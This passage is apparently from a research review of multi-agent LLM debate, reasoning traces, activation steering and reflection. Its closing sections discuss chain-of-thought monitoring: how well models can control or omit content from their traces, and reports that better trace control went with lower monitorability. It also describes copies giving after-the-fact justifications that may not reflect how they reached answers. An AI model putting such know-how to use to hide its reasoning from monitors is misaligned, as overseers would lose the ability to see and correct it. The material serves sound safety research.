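The sentence may still be true. A network processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word, and it may have compared B's argument with the notice at that stage, much as A goes on to describe. Or A may have accepted B's answer without checking it against the notice. The early-answer test can't distinguish these cases, because in both A already favours 15:15 when the experimenter stops it. A better test would delete the first-Sunday rule from A's copy of the notice and leave B's reply unchanged. If A still moved to 15:15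 and still gave the notice as its reason, its explanation would be wrong.

In either case B's message caused the change, and that message is in the transcript. Readers can often learn more about why A switched from what A read just beforehand than from the reasons A gives. This is a problem for systems that show users only a closing explanation, because the whole transcript can be informative even when the last speaker's reasons are not.

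The message that changed A's answer may not faithfully describe how B reached its own. B might have reached 15:15 in some other way and then written an argument that led A to switch. Similarly, even if A's reply played no part in A's decision, the program puts it into the other copies' prompts in the next round, where it may change C's answer. A reader tracing the result therefore can't ignore one copy's after-the-fact justification, because it can cause another copy's answer.

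Copies do not always mention the others when they reply. In longer, twelve-round debates, Qwen referred to the other copies in about a fifth of its replies. Llama did so in 39% of replies early in the debate and 60% near the end. These figures include replies that kept the same answer, so they don't show how often a copy failed to mention an influence that changed its answer. They do suggest that searching for phrases like "another solver pointed out" would be a poor way to find such influences.

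### Agreement and shared errors

Users may also treat agreement as a kind of explanation, for example when three copies of the model check the notice and all answer 15:15. Batra and colleagues tested how strongly such agreement supports an answer. They used questions with a reference answer and fixed options, and excluded cases with unreadable replies.

Debate raised accuracy by 1.2 points over a vote on the opening answers in both Qwen and Gemma. In Llama it raised accuracy by 0.5 points, which may be chance. In all three models, the three copies gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The rate rose from 6.6% to 9.8% of questions for Qwen, from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama, and by 3.6 points for Gemma.

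When three copies of a model began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases, depending on the model. In Qwen the share was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so a reader could not have judged the answer by seeing the third copy switch to it. When the original majority was wrong, all three copies ended up supporting its answer in 76% of debates in both Qwen and Llama. With reflection, this happened 54% of the time in Qwen and 43% in Llama.

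On a subset of 600 questions, Batra and colleagues continued for twelve rounds. Among questions on which the copies had initially disagreed, three debating copies ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 effective independent voters, while three reflecting copies were still worth 1.70 to 2.10. Agreement on a wrong answer also became common on these questions, reaching 40.0% after debate and 20.9% after reflection with Qwen, but these percentages are very uncertain because they come from only about 45 groups.

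Between rounds 6 and 11, the debating groups' results shifted by only about half a percentage point, although the copies wrote roughly eight million tokens. Replies also grew longer over the debate, by an average of 224 characters in Qwen and 573 in Llama. This pattern is close to what the justifying account predicts. An operator who wants to know how the copies reached their answer will usually learn more from the first exchange than from the next ten.

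These results all come from one debate format, one set of English-language questions, and models small enough for the researchers to intervene inside them. Batra and colleagues do not claim that the effects would be the same size elsewhere. Stronger models that reason at length before replying could depend more on what they write, at least on problems they can't solve in one step.

### The same answer for different reasons

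Even when copies of a model agree on an answer, they may disagree about why it is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with a medical case in which three copies recommend atropine for a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each copy gives a different account of how the drug works, and at most one account can be correct. A vote on the treatment would not reveal this disagreement.

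Wang and Yang ran debates among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on two sets of medical questions, MedQA, which has four options per question, and MedThink-Bench, which has three to ten. They compared explanations only from copies that had chosen the majority answer. They divided each explanation into steps and matched every step with the closest one in another copy's explanation. One program scored how similar the matched steps were in meaning, and another checked them for contradictions.

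On MedThink-Bench, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 14.4% before the debate to 5.4% after it. Average similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion, because the copies appear to agree more while their reasoning has less in common.

The evidence is mixed. Debate lowered the combined score by 0.30 standard deviations compared with independent voting on MedThink-Bench, and by 1.32 in a smaller trial with Llama 3.3 70B. On MedQA the difference was 0.08, which could easily be chance.

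The evidence for a fall in contradictions is weaker. The measure leaves out questions without a majority answer, which after debate made up 15.2% of MedQA and 14.2% of MedThink-Bench. If Wang and Yang count all of these as complete contradictions, debate has more contradictions than independent voting on both tests. That assumption is extreme, but the exclusions are hard to interpret even without it. Debate scored 84.2% on the 500 MedQA questions, so unless some of the 76 excluded questions counted as correct, only three of the other 424 answers were wrong. It is therefore unclear how many of the excluded debates really ended in a three-way split.

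Different reasons for the same answer aren't always a bad sign. If two doctors recommend the same treatment, one because of a blood test and the other because of a scan, their agreement is more reassuring than if both had cited the blood test. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar explanations in each set of debates. On MedQA, 23 of these involved different but compatible reasoning, 11 involved a copy that gave no reasoning steps, and only two involved conflicting facts. Under a similarity score, the first group counts as failures, while copies that repeat one another's mistakes would score well.

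A comparison with expert explanations is easier to interpret. For each MedThink-Bench question, medical experts listed the reasoning points that a good answer should include. Explanations from independent copies covered 88.8% of these points, and those after debate covered 80.2%. On this measure, explanations included fewer of the relevant reasons after debate, while accuracy stayed at 41.5%.

As a remedy, Wang and Yang changed the prompt so that every step had to contain a claim and a ground for it, meaning a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. During the debate, each copy also had to state whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was extending another copy's claim. A copy that disagreed had to supply its own ground. Wang and Yang also instructed the copies not to change their answers merely because others disagreed.

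Similarity after debate rose to 0.914 on MedThink-Bench, and coverage of the experts' points recovered to 85.6%. Part of the similarity could have come from the shared format, but when Wang and Yang deleted the labels from the text, the advantage over ordinary debate shrank by only 6–10%. The format still requires copies to respond to one another's claims, which tends to make their vocabulary more alike.

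Accuracy was 2.4 to 4 points lower with the remedy than with ordinary debate in all three trials, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The new format also exposed more conflicting facts, which appeared in 12 of the 50 correct MedQA answers with the least similar explanations, up from two. This helps anyone auditing the system, because a specific false claim is easier to catch than a vague one.

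The format cannot show that the ground led to the answer. In the museum debate, A might write "Claim: last admission is 15:15. Ground: the museum closes an hour early on first Sundays." A reader can confirm the ground by checking the notice, but A could have settled on 15:15 because B did, and looked for a ground afterwards. In the medical debates, even confirming the ground takes extra work, because the copies drew their grounds from memory and might have misremembered a guideline.

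### Whether the evidence supports the text

Shin measured groundedness more directly, by comparing replies with supplied evidence. GPT-4o splits a reply into factual claims, and the method finds the evidence passage that best supports each one. It then multiplies the similarity in meaning between the claim and the passage by 1 if another program finds that the claim follows from the passage, or by 0 otherwise. The reply's score is the average over its claims. A reply with one supported claim at a similarity of 0.8 and one unsupported claim would score 0.4.

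Shin gave GPT-4o 300 scientific claims to check against research abstracts and compared 16 ways of doing so. These six show the main pattern.

| Method | Accuracy | Groundedness score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| One copy, asked to reason by questioning itself | 54.1% | 0.221 |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| DebateCV debate | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate ending in a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
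| Questioning with a fresh look at the evidence each round | 48.2% | 0.343 |

The most dramatic result is the 0.006 for debate with a majority vote, where the text that Shin scored was a verdict of about 30 characters with no reasons in it. Shin describes this result as the elimination of reasoning, but the score reflects missing text and does not show whether the copies reasoned worse. The museum system would do just as badly if someone scored only its output, "15:15", even if all nine replies behind it quoted the notice correctly. Shin's own explanation is that a vote tally contains no claims to check. The near-zero scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on a second set of claims based on Wikipedia, have the same cause and add no evidence about debate.

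A system that shows users only the verdict gives them no explanation, so its low score reflects a real shortcoming in what it displays. Logging the replies and showing them on request would fix this without changing the debate.

The scores of about 0.2 for the other two debates are more informative because those methods produced actual arguments. However, one copy questioning itself scored only 0.221, so a drop of this size doesn't require a debate. Within SocraSynth debates, scores fell only slightly, from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, and the first-round score was already less than half the 0.349 of a direct answer. Much of the gap was therefore probably there before any debater had responded to another. On the Wikipedia claims, the difference between SocraSynth and a direct answer was under a tenth of a standard deviation.

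The methods rank in the opposite order on FActScore, another established measure, which estimates the fraction of a text's individual claims that are true. SocraSynth scored 0.59 and the direct answer 0.32. The debaters seem to have added background facts that were often correct but did not appear in the supplied abstracts. That is a fault if the task is to judge a claim from those abstracts alone, but may be harmless otherwise.

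Human ratings did not settle which score to trust. Shin asked three people to rate how well the reasoning in 200 items reflected the evidence, and all three gave the same rating on only 4.5% of them. Their overall agreement was about chance level. Shin concludes that such ratings are too unstable to calibrate an automatic score, but without them the automatic score has no human standard to support it.

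When the model reread the evidence in every round, its grounding score was nearly as high as that of a direct answer. A similar method, in which the model questioned itself without returning to the evidence, scored 0.308, which suggests that rereading helped. Despite the better grounding, accuracy was more than 10 points below that of a direct answer.

Shin used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are larger than the models Batra and colleagues used but well behind the best systems of late 2026. In a debate, a stronger model might stay closer to its evidence, or it might write more convincing reasons for an answer it had already chosen. Researchers could not tell which had happened from a groundedness score.

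## Dialogue inside a single reasoning trace

A single reasoning trace can read like an argument even though it has no separate speakers. Kim and colleagues found conversational behaviours in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They call this a "society of thought" and argue that it helps explain why these models are more accurate than ordinary ones. If they are right, reasoning models benefit from self-dialogue even without a debate program.

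### Labelling behaviours and voices

Kim and colleagues collected traces from six models on 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and instruction following. Two of the models were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and the other four were ordinary chat models. The chat models included DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares one with QwQ-32B.

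Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted the four conversational behaviours. Its counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's, with scores ranging from 0.63 for questions followed by answers to 0.86 for conflicts between viewpoints, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows how much the share of traces with each behaviour differed between each reasoning model and its relative, after adjusting for the problem and trace length.

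| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 (points) | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shifting to another viewpoint | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Setting viewpoints in conflict | none listed | 29.3 |
| Reconciling viewpoints | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Conflict, which is most like debate, is the only behaviour for which Kim and colleagues list no significant gap between the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1's traces were more conversational on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple ones.

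These comparisons show that reasoning models write more conversationally, but they don't show that this makes the models more accurate, because training a model to reason also changes many other things. In a statistical model of the traces, conversational behaviours and social roles such as asking and disagreeing accounted for a little over 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. That estimate assumes that nothing else makes a trace both more conversational and more likely to end in a right answer.

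Gemini estimated how many voices, or viewpoints, a trace contained, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each voice, described its expertise, and assigned every word to a voice. Gemini identified seven voices in DeepSeek-R1's trace for rewriting a sentence, including one that suggested wordings and one that objected to changes of meaning. It identified only one voice in DeepSeek-V3's attempt.

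Kim and colleagues checked this method on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how often Gemini finds several voices in one person's writing. Someone solving a puzzle alone may also write "Wait, that can't be right", and Gemini might count this as a second speaker. Worked solutions by single authors would make a better test.

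The personality scores raise a similar doubt. The voices in reasoning models' traces varied most in neuroticism and agreeableness. A passage that objects to an earlier step will probably look disagreeable, so these scores may partly measure the same objections again.

### Strengthening one feature

To test whether conversation affects accuracy, Kim and colleagues changed a model's activations while it was writing. This technique is called activation steering. At each layer, the activations form a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for a direction d in these numbers that goes with some property of the text, such as surprise, and then add a multiple of it:

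h′ = h + s × d

A positive strength s pushes the network towards the property, and a negative one pushes it away. The network's weights and the prompt stay the same.

Kim and colleagues found their direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learned to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a set of 32,768. They looked for features that appeared mostly in conversations and near the start of sentences, and chose number 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. They chose it because research on human conversation links surprise to a change of perspective.

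The steering experiment used a Llama model with eight billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic game about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, the unsteered model got 27.1% right. It got 54.8% right at a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Raising the strength to 15 in either direction lowered accuracy.

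Positive steering also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent, even after adjusting for length. The average trace gained almost six checks of a result against the target, along with more backtracking and intermediate goals.

The control features suggest that conversation in general had a much smaller effect than feature 30939. Kim and colleagues sampled 300 other features with above-average links to conversation and 300 with below-average links, and tried each on 16 problems. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.2 points more than the others. Feature 30939 had raised it by 27.7 points, so most of its effect was specific to that feature. The comparison may also overstate the effect of conversation, because the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences and the others did not. Intervening at the start of a sentence may redirect the reasoning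 more easily, whatever the feature represents.

Length may also explain the gap between the 27.1% and 54.8% figures, which do not compare answers of equal length. In an example that Kim and colleagues print, the unsteered model wrote one short paragraph and gave an equation containing 2.5, 1.5 and 3, none of which it was allowed to use. The steered model wrote a very long trace, tried dozens of combinations and found a correct one. A fair control would let the unsteered model keep trying until it had written as much as the steered model.

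In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered the same small model towards reflection, using the average difference in activations between steps that began with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me check" and all other steps. On competition maths, the traces grew by half, but accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 86.9%. On school maths, the traces more than doubled in length, and accuracy rose by 0.16 percentage points.

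The starting points differ as well as the methods. Before steering, the model already wrote about 4,000 tokens on the competition problems, but it had barely begun to reason in the Countdown example. Feature 30939 may therefore have worked mainly by triggering the long search the model already did on other tasks. Comparing the lengths of all the Countdown traces would help settle this.

### Training on dialogue or monologue

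Kim and colleagues also trained small models on Countdown to see whether conversation would appear without anyone asking for it. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting the other 10%. A Qwen model with three billion weights went from getting almost no answers right to getting about 58% right over 250 training steps.

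During training, the model increasingly asked and answered its own questions and raised conflicting viewpoints, even though nothing directly rewarded this. By step 120 it was using "we" and making remarks such as "Again no luck". Reconciliation between viewpoints hardly increased. Shifts of viewpoint rose until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. The model seems to have been trying and dropping ideas more than working toward a compromise between them.

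In a second experiment, one group of models was trained on worked examples written as dialogues between two, three or four personas before reinforcement learning began, and another group was trained on solutions in a single voice. Both sets of examples covered the same problems and ended in correct answers.

| Model and training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
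| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues write in their main text that the models trained on dialogue also end up more accurate, but in a figure caption they write that the two groups eventually converge. The safer conclusion is that the dialogues made learning faster.

It is also unclear which part of the dialogues helped. In the printed example, two personas reach 20, notice that they need 32 and recalculate, while the matching monologue goes straight to the answer and checks it. So only the dialogue shows a model how to recover from a false start. A monologue with the same false start and recovery would better isolate the effect of having two speakers.

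*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares two authors with the study, later made the stronger claim that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of models like DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on hard tasks. The study's experiments don't establish this. The researchers steered an eight-billion-parameter model and trained three-billion-parameter ones, mostly on one arithmetic game, but did not intervene in DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. The study itself is more careful and leaves open whether a trace is a discussion among simulated speakers or one system's imitation of such a discussion.

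### Persona directions inside the network

If the voices in a trace corresponded to separate processes, researchers might find signs of those processes in the activations. Steering feature 30939 activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, but a text that covers more ideas in more tones would probably activate a wider range anyway. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for specific roles instead.

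They took eight personas from a theory of how people solve maths problems: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. To find the planner's direction, they had a model answer questions under instructions such as "Respond like a strategic planner", and again under instructions such as "Do not plan or outline." They subtracted the average activations of the second set from those of the first. As the model reasoned about a new question, they measured how closely its activations aligned with each of the eight directions. They call the eight curves a polylogue, and stress that the word does not imply separate agents or voices.

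On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a trace and the arbiter direction at the end, which is a sensible order. But the eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent ones, depending on the model.

To compare the curves with the text, a larger Llama model labelled every paragraph with the persona it expressed. Herrmann and colleagues then ranked the eight directions by their strength in each paragraph. A paragraph scored 1 if the labelled persona's direction came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Random rankings would average 0.34. A stricter baseline used one fixed ranking for every paragraph, with the most common label first.

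| Model | Text match, persona directions | Text match, fixed ranking | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The activations did better than the fixed ranking in only two of the four models, and never by more than 0.05. A paragraph can explore, solve and check at once, so giving it a single label may understate the match. Even so, these activations provide little support for reading a paragraph as "the verifier is speaking".

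Herrmann and colleagues also used the curves to predict whether an answer would be right. The predictions were well above chance but not clearly better than those from eight random directions, so most of the useful information was available without reference to personas. In the DeepSeek-derived model, the best single predictor of a wrong answer was a strong monitor direction at the very end of the trace, which suggests that the model was still unsure when it stopped.

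For the steering experiment, Herrmann and colleagues picked the five persona signals that best predicted correctness in each model and strengthened or weakened them in the relevant paragraphs. The test had 504 questions, so the three improvements amount to about 4, 11 and 22 extra correct answers, while Phi-4-reasoning lost about 73. They give no significance estimates, and they had tuned the steering layer and strength on a different set of personas, which may have contributed to Phi-4-reasoning's decline. They also compared steering only with no steering, not with steering in random directions, so even the improvements can't be credited to the personas.

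Phi-4-reasoning had the best match between activations and text, but steering harmed it badly. A direction that tracks a model's text is evidently not always safe for controlling its behavior.

None of this refutes Kim and colleagues, who studied different behaviours and a different task. A better method might find cleaner persona directions. But the evidence for separate voices comes mostly from the text the model writes, and a single network can write a convincing argument between a proposer and a critic even if it has no separate proposer or critic inside it.

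### Checks that come after the answer

Phrases such as "Wait, let me check" are among the clearest signs of dialogue in a trace. Several studies have found that these phrases very rarely lead to a correction once the model has reached an answer.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human readers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

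Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure is low partly because the first answer was often right, leaving nothing to correct. But even after a wrong answer, the next answer was right only about 4% to 6% of the time in small models that Kang and colleagues trained themselves. Training on more examples of successful correction did not raise that rate.

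*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found even less correction in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

But better reflection seems possible. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace just after that answer, and prompted the model to find the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model solved 43 of them. They used this prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the prompt would make the model abandon a right answer. The model might also have solved some of the 62 by simply starting again. They report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitors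 itself more effectively, so the weakness may be diminishing.

Removing reflection can save a lot of computation. Yan and colleagues steered QwQ-32B away from reflection, which cut its tokens on school maths by 32% and its accuracy by 0.14 points. The same steering lowered the small Llama model's accuracy on competition maths by 3.8 points, so its reflections were helping there. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and by 5.8 on the hardest test. An operator who cares about the hardest questions may find that loss too large.

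### Before and after the first answer

The findings on conversation and on reflection are easier to reconcile if we separate what comes before the first proposed answer in a trace from what comes after. Kang and colleagues measured only what comes after. They counted any earlier objection or change of plan as part of the first try, and most of the conversation in Countdown happens before the first answer.

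In the steered trace that Kim and colleagues print, the model has to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. It repeatedly writes "Wait" and "Another idea" as it abandons combinations that miss the target, and these interruptions move the search along. Eventually it works out that 46 + 54 is 100 and 52 − 77 is −25, which add up to 75. The later interruptions change nothing, as the model checks the sum, confirms that it has used each number once, and recalculates the sum.

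Countdown suits this kind of search unusually well because finding the right combination is hard but comparing a result with the target is easy, so a model can reliably reject its own wrong combinations. In the museum question, by contrast, a copy that has overlooked the first-Sunday rule can check its subtraction several times and get 16:15 every time, because nothing in the calculation points to the missing rule.

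Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence about timing in *Reasoning Theater*. They cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict each model's final answer in three ways. First, they used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Second, they forced the model to answer immediately, much as Batra and colleagues did with debating copies. Third, they had a separate model read the trace so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

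On MMLU-Redux, a test that relies mainly on recall, the probe could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader of the text could. The rest of the trace read like deliberation, although the answer was already available inside the network. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually. In DeepSeek-R1, it improved at almost the same rate as the reader of the text, but in GPT-OSS there was still a noticeable gap between the two.

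This fits the other results for DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues found its traces most conversational on hard problems, including graduate-level science, where the model usually hasn't settled on an answer when it starts to write. Kang and colleagues found more reflection after the first answer on easier problems across their eight models. On these problems, an answer comes early and leaves more room to confirm it.

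Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in traces with a large shift in the probe's prediction, so these behaviours seem to go with real uncertainty. The results were inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same moment as the shifts. A "Wait" may therefore show that a question was difficult for the model without marking where its answer changed. Yan and colleagues also found that the small Llama model's word choices were more uncertain just before a reflection than before other steps.

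The same division may explain why training on conversational traces helps. Kang and colleagues trained models on traces cut off after one to six proposed answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models trained on traces with six answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better reflection for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces exposed the models to more ways of solving a problem. The dialogues in Kim and colleagues' training experiment may have had the same effect.

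Some evidence complicates this account, because checks made during the search often find no mistake either. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) covers checks of both intermediate results and final answers, and reports that about 85–95% of them merely confirm the earlier reasoning. The few that find a mistake could still matter a great deal, since an early error can make everything after it wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) shows that even a small Qwen model can often locate the first wrong step in a calculation with one planted error. But the model had been told to look for an error, which is much easier than suspecting one unprompted.

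d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, present the strongest counter-evidence. They examined over a million traces from small Qwen and Llama models on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Changes of strategy in the middle of a trace appeared in only about 6.3% of them and usually went with lower accuracy. Hard problems probably cause some of this, since they lead to both more changes and more errors. When the researchers added a prompt to reconsider in cases where the model was uncertain, accuracy on competition maths rose by 8.4 points, although the prompt also gave the model another attempt. For models of this size, a spontaneous change of course seems to be mainly a sign of trouble.

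An experiment could test the division directly by strengthening feature 30939 only before the model proposes an answer in one condition and only afterward in another, with the same number of tokens in both. If dialogue helps mainly by widening the search, nearly all of the gain should come from the first condition. If the second condition produced a similar gain, that would mean the later checks help more than the studies of reflection suggest.

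## Instruction tests: how far models and operators can shape the dialogue

Activation steering needs access to a model's internals. Most operators have only the prompt, so they have to ask in words for a different trace or debate. Until recently, models were very bad at shaping their own traces on request. Copies of a model in a debate will agree or object almost on command, but this rarely changes their answers.

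### Rules for a reasoning trace

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate science question or a software repair, with one rule about the trace. A model might have to solve a genetics problem without writing "chromosome" in its reasoning, or use only lower-case letters, or end every sentence with a given word. The score is the share of traces that follow the rule.

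Thirteen leading reasoning models followed rules about their reasoning traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They were much better at following the same kinds of rules in their final output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time in its final output and 2.7% of the time in its trace (the conference abstract gives 5% for the trace). The models had usually understood the rule. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, they often remarked in the trace that they were breaking it, then continued to do so.

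Within two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, although the advantage tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and when the problems were harder. A small OLMo model's control also fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths.

Length may matter partly because longer traces give a model more chances to break a rule. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each sentence, it has about a 61% chance of completing a 50-sentence trace without breaking one, but only about a 5% chance for a 300-sentence trace. Reinforcement learning often makes traces longer, so its effect may overlap with that of length. The problem may also extend beyond traces. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Li and colleagues, found that training models to reason often weakened their ability to follow instructions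 on maths problems, especially in long responses.

OpenAI welcomes the low scores because a model that can't keep one word out of its trace would probably also struggle to leave out evidence of misbehaviour while still doing the reasoning it needs. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by four percentage points at most. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that improved control, but the prompts it found helped little with rules that weren't used in the search.

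This reassurance is indirect, because the tests use harmless rules that a user states openly, and hiding something might take a kind of control they don't cover. Monitoring can also fail when a model has no control over its trace. For example, developers could damage the trace by rewarding or penalising its wording during training. On easy questions, a model may not need to write down the step a monitor is looking for.

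### A habit of starting with "Okay"

Part of the reason for the low scores is simply how traces begin, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) shows. Without any rule, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gave "Okay" a probability of more than 99% as the first word. A rule such as "reason in capital letters" barely changed this, so the model wrote "Okay" and broke the rule immediately. On four rules of this type, about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule with their first word or symbol.

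The researchers then banned "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words and let the models continue as normal. Average compliance across eight rules rose from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. When the prompt also included an example of a trace that followed the rule, compliance reached 49.0% and 37.4%. These models evidently had more control than their original scores indicated, and their habit of opening with these words had lowered those scores.

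The interventions mostly helped models follow rules about adding or restyling text, but their effect on rules about omitting text was less consistent. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding and restyling tended to be slightly worse at omitting, with an average correlation of −0.29. Models that could add to or restyle their traces also tended to be easier to monitor, while those that could omit things were often harder to monitor. Twelve models and two omission rules are too few to confirm these patterns, but Van Deventer and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the two kinds of control separately.

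In self-dialogue, a copy's ability to omit things from its reasoning is more worrying than its ability to change the style. An auditor can still follow reasoning written in capital letters, but would miss a great deal if a copy could leave out how another copy influenced it.

### Scores since March

OpenAI reports results by trace length because long traces are much harder to control. At about 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rule in 0.7% of its traces, GPT-5.5 in 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was the highest of the three but still very low, and the model was on average about as monitorable as GPT-5.5.

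Controllability scores jumped with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. The news site Forkast gives 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Sol's scores are thus 1.3%, 16.1% and 48%, so a controllability score is hard to interpret without knowing the trace length and the set of rules used. Both comparisons still show a large increase from Sol to Astra, but the institute found that even Astra's control diminished significantly over longer stretches of reasoning.

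The reassurance from March has therefore weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its monitorability has decreased. Finding both changes in one model does not prove that one caused the other. But Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* that a model they had trained to control its trace revealed less to a monitor even when nobody told it to hide anything.

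Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control, which also qualifies the finding that reinforcement learning reduces it. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, so the fall in control in one small model trained on maths is a poor guide to other models.

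### Asking for disagreement

An operator who sets up a debate usually wants the copies to challenge one another, and the obvious approach is to tell them to. Qian tested how well this works, using 50 multiple-choice opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. These questions have no reference answer, so the study measures whether models change their answers, not whether the changes are correct.

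Committees of two or three members held the debates. One set of committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another used three different GPT-5.6 models, and the last combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers. Each member first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph explaining it. The members then replied to one another for four or five turns.

A program assigned a tone to every turn. The friendly instruction told the member to look for common ground and concede points readily. The hostile one told it to stress-test every position, including its own, and not to agree merely to be agreeable. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone. With each reply, the member also labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering and restated its option and position.

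Qian analysed the debates in five ways. The first used the agreement label, and the second checked that label by having a model from outside the committee judge how much agreement the reply expressed. The other three examined whether a member's answer changed from one turn to the next, how the probabilities behind the answer changed, and whether the last answer differed from the first.

| Two-member debates between | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Turns on which a member changed its option |
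|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Models from different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Tone changed the share of replies in strong agreement by more than 60 percentage points in every row. The outside judge gave the same label as the member for 82–92% of replies, depending on the committee, so the members' labels mostly matched what they had written. But even the hostile debates were mild. Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra usually moved from strong to qualified agreement, and members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies across the study.

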